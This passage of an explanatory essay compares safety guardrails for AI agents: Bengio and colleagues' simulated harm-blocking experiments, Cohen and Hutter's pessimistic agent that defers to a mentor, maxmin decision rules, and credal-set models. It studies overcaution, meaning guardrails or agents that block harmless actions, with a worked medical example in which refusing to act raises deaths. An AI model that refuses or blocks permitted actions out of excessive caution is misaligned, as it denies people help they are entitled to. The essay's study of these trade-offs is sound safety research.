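Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions. Each action had ten features, all 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features raised the reward. The agent began by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists and updated after every reward. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes.

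One guardrail used the average probability of harm, and another used the highest probability in the cautious set. A third used the true probability, which would not be available in practice. Each guardrail blocked any action whose probability of harm, measured its way, exceeded a chosen limit, and the episode ended if it blocked every action.

With strict limits, the agent never died when the guardrail used the average prediction. With looser limits, it died often and generally earned less than with the all-knowing guardrail. But the agent also died often with the all-knowing guardrail at a limit of 0.1, because small risks add up. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death 25 times has a 93% chance of dying, and even a 1% risk taken 25 times gives a 22% chance.

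With $\alpha$ near 0, the cautious set blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward, even with a loose limit. With $\alpha$ near 1, it blocked very little and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the average prediction, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. A simpler rule, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, was about as restrictive as the cautious set with a low $\alpha$. That rule has its own guarantee, but only for independent data from a fixed source, and only after an unspecified amount of it.

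The experiment favored the average because the hidden list was drawn at random from the agent's own prior, and a posterior average is calibrated under that condition. The true list was also always among the agent's hypotheses. The results therefore show what the agent loses by being cautious when its model is right, but they don't test either rule against a harm that none of its hypotheses predicts.

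A separate test measured how often the cautious set's bound was at least as high as the true risk. With a prior of 1/1,024 on each list, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001. At higher values of $\alpha$, the bound still held far more often than guaranteed. This good overall record came from less dangerous actions, because for actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually too low when $\alpha$ was high.

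### The cost of excess caution

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is letting the agent defer to a mentor, who may be a person, as in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). Cohen and Hutter's agent collects the most probable theories until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst case among them. In the example above, a 95% share would exclude the third theory, but a 98% share would include it. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor's way of acting looks sufficiently better than the worst case of the agent's own plan.

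Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Designers don't need to know which events to fear, but the set of theories must be broad enough to include some that match all observations until a given event first occurs and predict disaster when it does.

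This approach addresses the problem of unforeseen harm, but the true theory must still be in the set, and the full calculation is intractable. Considering such a broad set of theories also makes harmless novelties look dangerous, which is why the agent needs a mentor. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Refusing to act can also be dangerous. Suppose the three theories in the table concern a drug that cures an infection but may kill the patient, and that 30% of untreated patients die. Under the third theory, a treated patient has a 95% chance of death, so a doctor following a worst-case rule that includes this theory would withhold the drug. This would raise the average risk of death from 3.9% to 30%.

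*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) returns to the posterior average, describing an AI system that approximates it and a guardrail that compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. Suppose staying silent carries a 1% risk and answering carries the 3.9% from the table. Answering roughly quadruples the odds, so a guardrail that tolerates no more than a doubling would block the answer. A strict enough limit on the average can therefore respond to the risk the third theory predicts without a search for the worst case.

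The paper's main theorem bounds the probability of a different danger, that training produces a system whose errors combine to cause serious harm. But the theorem measures harm by the posterior's own forecasts, and the paper leaves open whether those forecasts account for the relevant hazards. The paper also assumes that staying silent is safe and that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk.

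### Preferring known odds

Economists and statisticians have long debated whether a single probability is enough for a decision. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colors. A person picks an urn, bets on the color of a ball drawn from it, and wins $100 if correct. Many people don't care which color they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences, because black and red in the second urn would each need a probability below one half, and the two must sum to one.

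In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set. Someone who thinks the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls values a bet on either color at $30, and a bet on the first urn at $50. Tossing a fair coin to choose the color makes the chance of winning 50% whatever the mixture, which removes the problem.

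They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if following this maxmin rule. One condition is that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, as with the coin toss. Another is that mixing each of two options with the same sure prize doesn't change which is better. The theorem derives the set of distributions from a person's preferences. It doesn't determine which distributions a careful person ought to include, so it can't ensure that the set contains the dangerous one.

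Maxmin also ignores how probable each distribution in the set is. For the factory's solvent, the harmful hypothesis had a weight of 5%, and under it an exposure without a mask had an expected cost of $900. A maxmin buyer would pay up to $900 for the mask even if that weight were 0.1%. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 such solvents, each with a 5% chance of being harmful, and a mask costs $500. Buying a mask for one exposure to each solvent would cost $500,000 and prevent an expected $45,000 of harm.

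Softer rules give results between these extremes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes the smooth-ambiguity model, which applies a function $\phi$ to each hypothesis's expected utility before averaging. A concave $\phi$ makes hypotheses with low expected utility count for more than their weight, while a linear $\phi$ gives ordinary Bayesian choice. The variational rule in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) still uses the worst case but penalizes less plausible distributions more, so they must predict larger losses to affect the decision. The table uses $\phi(u)=-e^{-u/300}$, with $u$ in dollars, and a variational penalty of $600 for the harmful hypothesis.

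| Rule | Highest price worth paying for the mask | Same, if nobody thought of the harmful hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | $45 | $0 |
| Smooth ambiguity | $201 | $0 |
| Variational | $300 | $0 |
| Maxmin | $900 | $0 |

Other rules for sets of distributions narrow the options without always choosing one. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* lists two. Maximality rules out an action only if another is better under every distribution, and E-admissibility keeps every action that is best under at least one. A $30 mask is worth buying if the solvent is harmful but not if it is harmless, so both rules allow either buying it or not.

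### Models that predict sets

Some researchers want machine-learning models to output sets of distributions, known as credal sets, instead of a single forecast. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that averaging smooths away epistemic uncertainty and that a single distribution can't express ignorance. Their example is the chance of drawing the ace of spades, which is 1/52 for a standard deck but unclear for a deck that may have duplicate or missing cards.

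In comparisons on CIFAR-10, models that predict sets or intervals recognized unfamiliar images better than Bayesian neural networks and ensembles did, and combined high accuracy with good calibration. But these tests didn't involve choosing actions. To compare credal sets with ordinary forecasts, researchers often reduce each set to the distribution at its center, which leaves a single probability for each outcome.

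A set is useful far from the data only if it grows there. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested whether sets grow as images of blood cells become more corrupted. The sets from earlier methods, many of which build them from disagreement among trained networks, barely grew as accuracy fell.

Löhr and colleagues instead build the set from the training examples most similar to the new input, as measured by a network's internal features. The set contains every distribution under which the probability of those examples is at least a chosen fraction of their probability under the best-fitting distribution. Suppose the fraction is 5% and all the similar examples are harmless. With the equivalent of 100 such examples, the set includes probabilities of harm up to 3%. With 10, the upper limit is 26%, and with one it is 95%.

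This method can indicate danger even if no trained network predicts harm, because the set includes every possible forecast that the nearby examples don't contradict. However, someone must have listed harm as a possible outcome, and the network's features must distinguish the unusual input from familiar ones. Löhr and colleagues say that this dependence on the features needs further study.

In their driving simulation, a short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, while a longer route is safe. One agent used estimated crash rates and tried to avoid the worst outcomes. Until the data included a crash, it estimated the risk as zero and took the short route. A second agent was equally averse to bad outcomes but used credal sets, and it never crashed, however few observations it had.

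The simulation did not include an agent that used a posterior average. If every crash rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after five safe crossings of a square, the average probability of a crash on the next crossing is 1/7. For a route across three such squares, the chance of a crash is about 37%, so a Bayesian agent would also have detected the danger. The experiment is good evidence against acting on a single best estimate, but it doesn't show that using a set of hypotheses is better than using an average.

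### Putting the caution in the loss or the prior

A Bayesian can reply that caution doesn't need a special decision rule, because the severity of harm belongs in the loss function. A guardrail limit of 5% makes sense if harm is about 20 times as bad as blocking a useful action. If harm is 100 times as bad, the limit should be about 1%, and the 3.9% average in the three-theory example is far too high.

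*Controlling the degree of caution in statistical inference* (2011) argues that a loss function can express someone's attitude to risk but not to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In Ellsberg's example, a correct bet pays $100 from either of two urns, one with a known 50% chance of winning and the other with an unknown chance that averages 50%. Because the payoffs are the same, no way of valuing money can make the first bet better than the second. The paper adds that people can prefer the known urn without being as cautious as a minimax rule requires.

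A Bayesian can answer that the preference gains nothing for a single bet, because the two bets are equally likely to win. When many outcomes are linked, ordinary risk aversion is already enough to distinguish the two situations. If the loss function counts a disaster as worse than the sum of its injuries, the factory's 100 exposures have a higher expected loss when they share a risk than when their risks are independent. Calculating this difference requires a joint forecast for all 100 exposures.

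Raising the loss assigned to harm doesn't help if every hypothesis gives harm zero probability, because any loss multiplied by zero is zero. If the hypotheses give harm a tiny probability, a large enough loss will block the action, but it may also block harmless ones.

The prior offers more room for caution about unforeseen harm. Analysts could reserve 2% probability for the possibility that an untested action goes wrong in some way they haven't imagined, and assume that it then does harm half the time. This would add about one percentage point to the risk of every untested action. Because the increase is the same for all of them, it doesn't help analysts choose among them. To help with that choice, the prior has to assign more of this risk to actions that are less like those already tried, so analysts must judge which differences matter.
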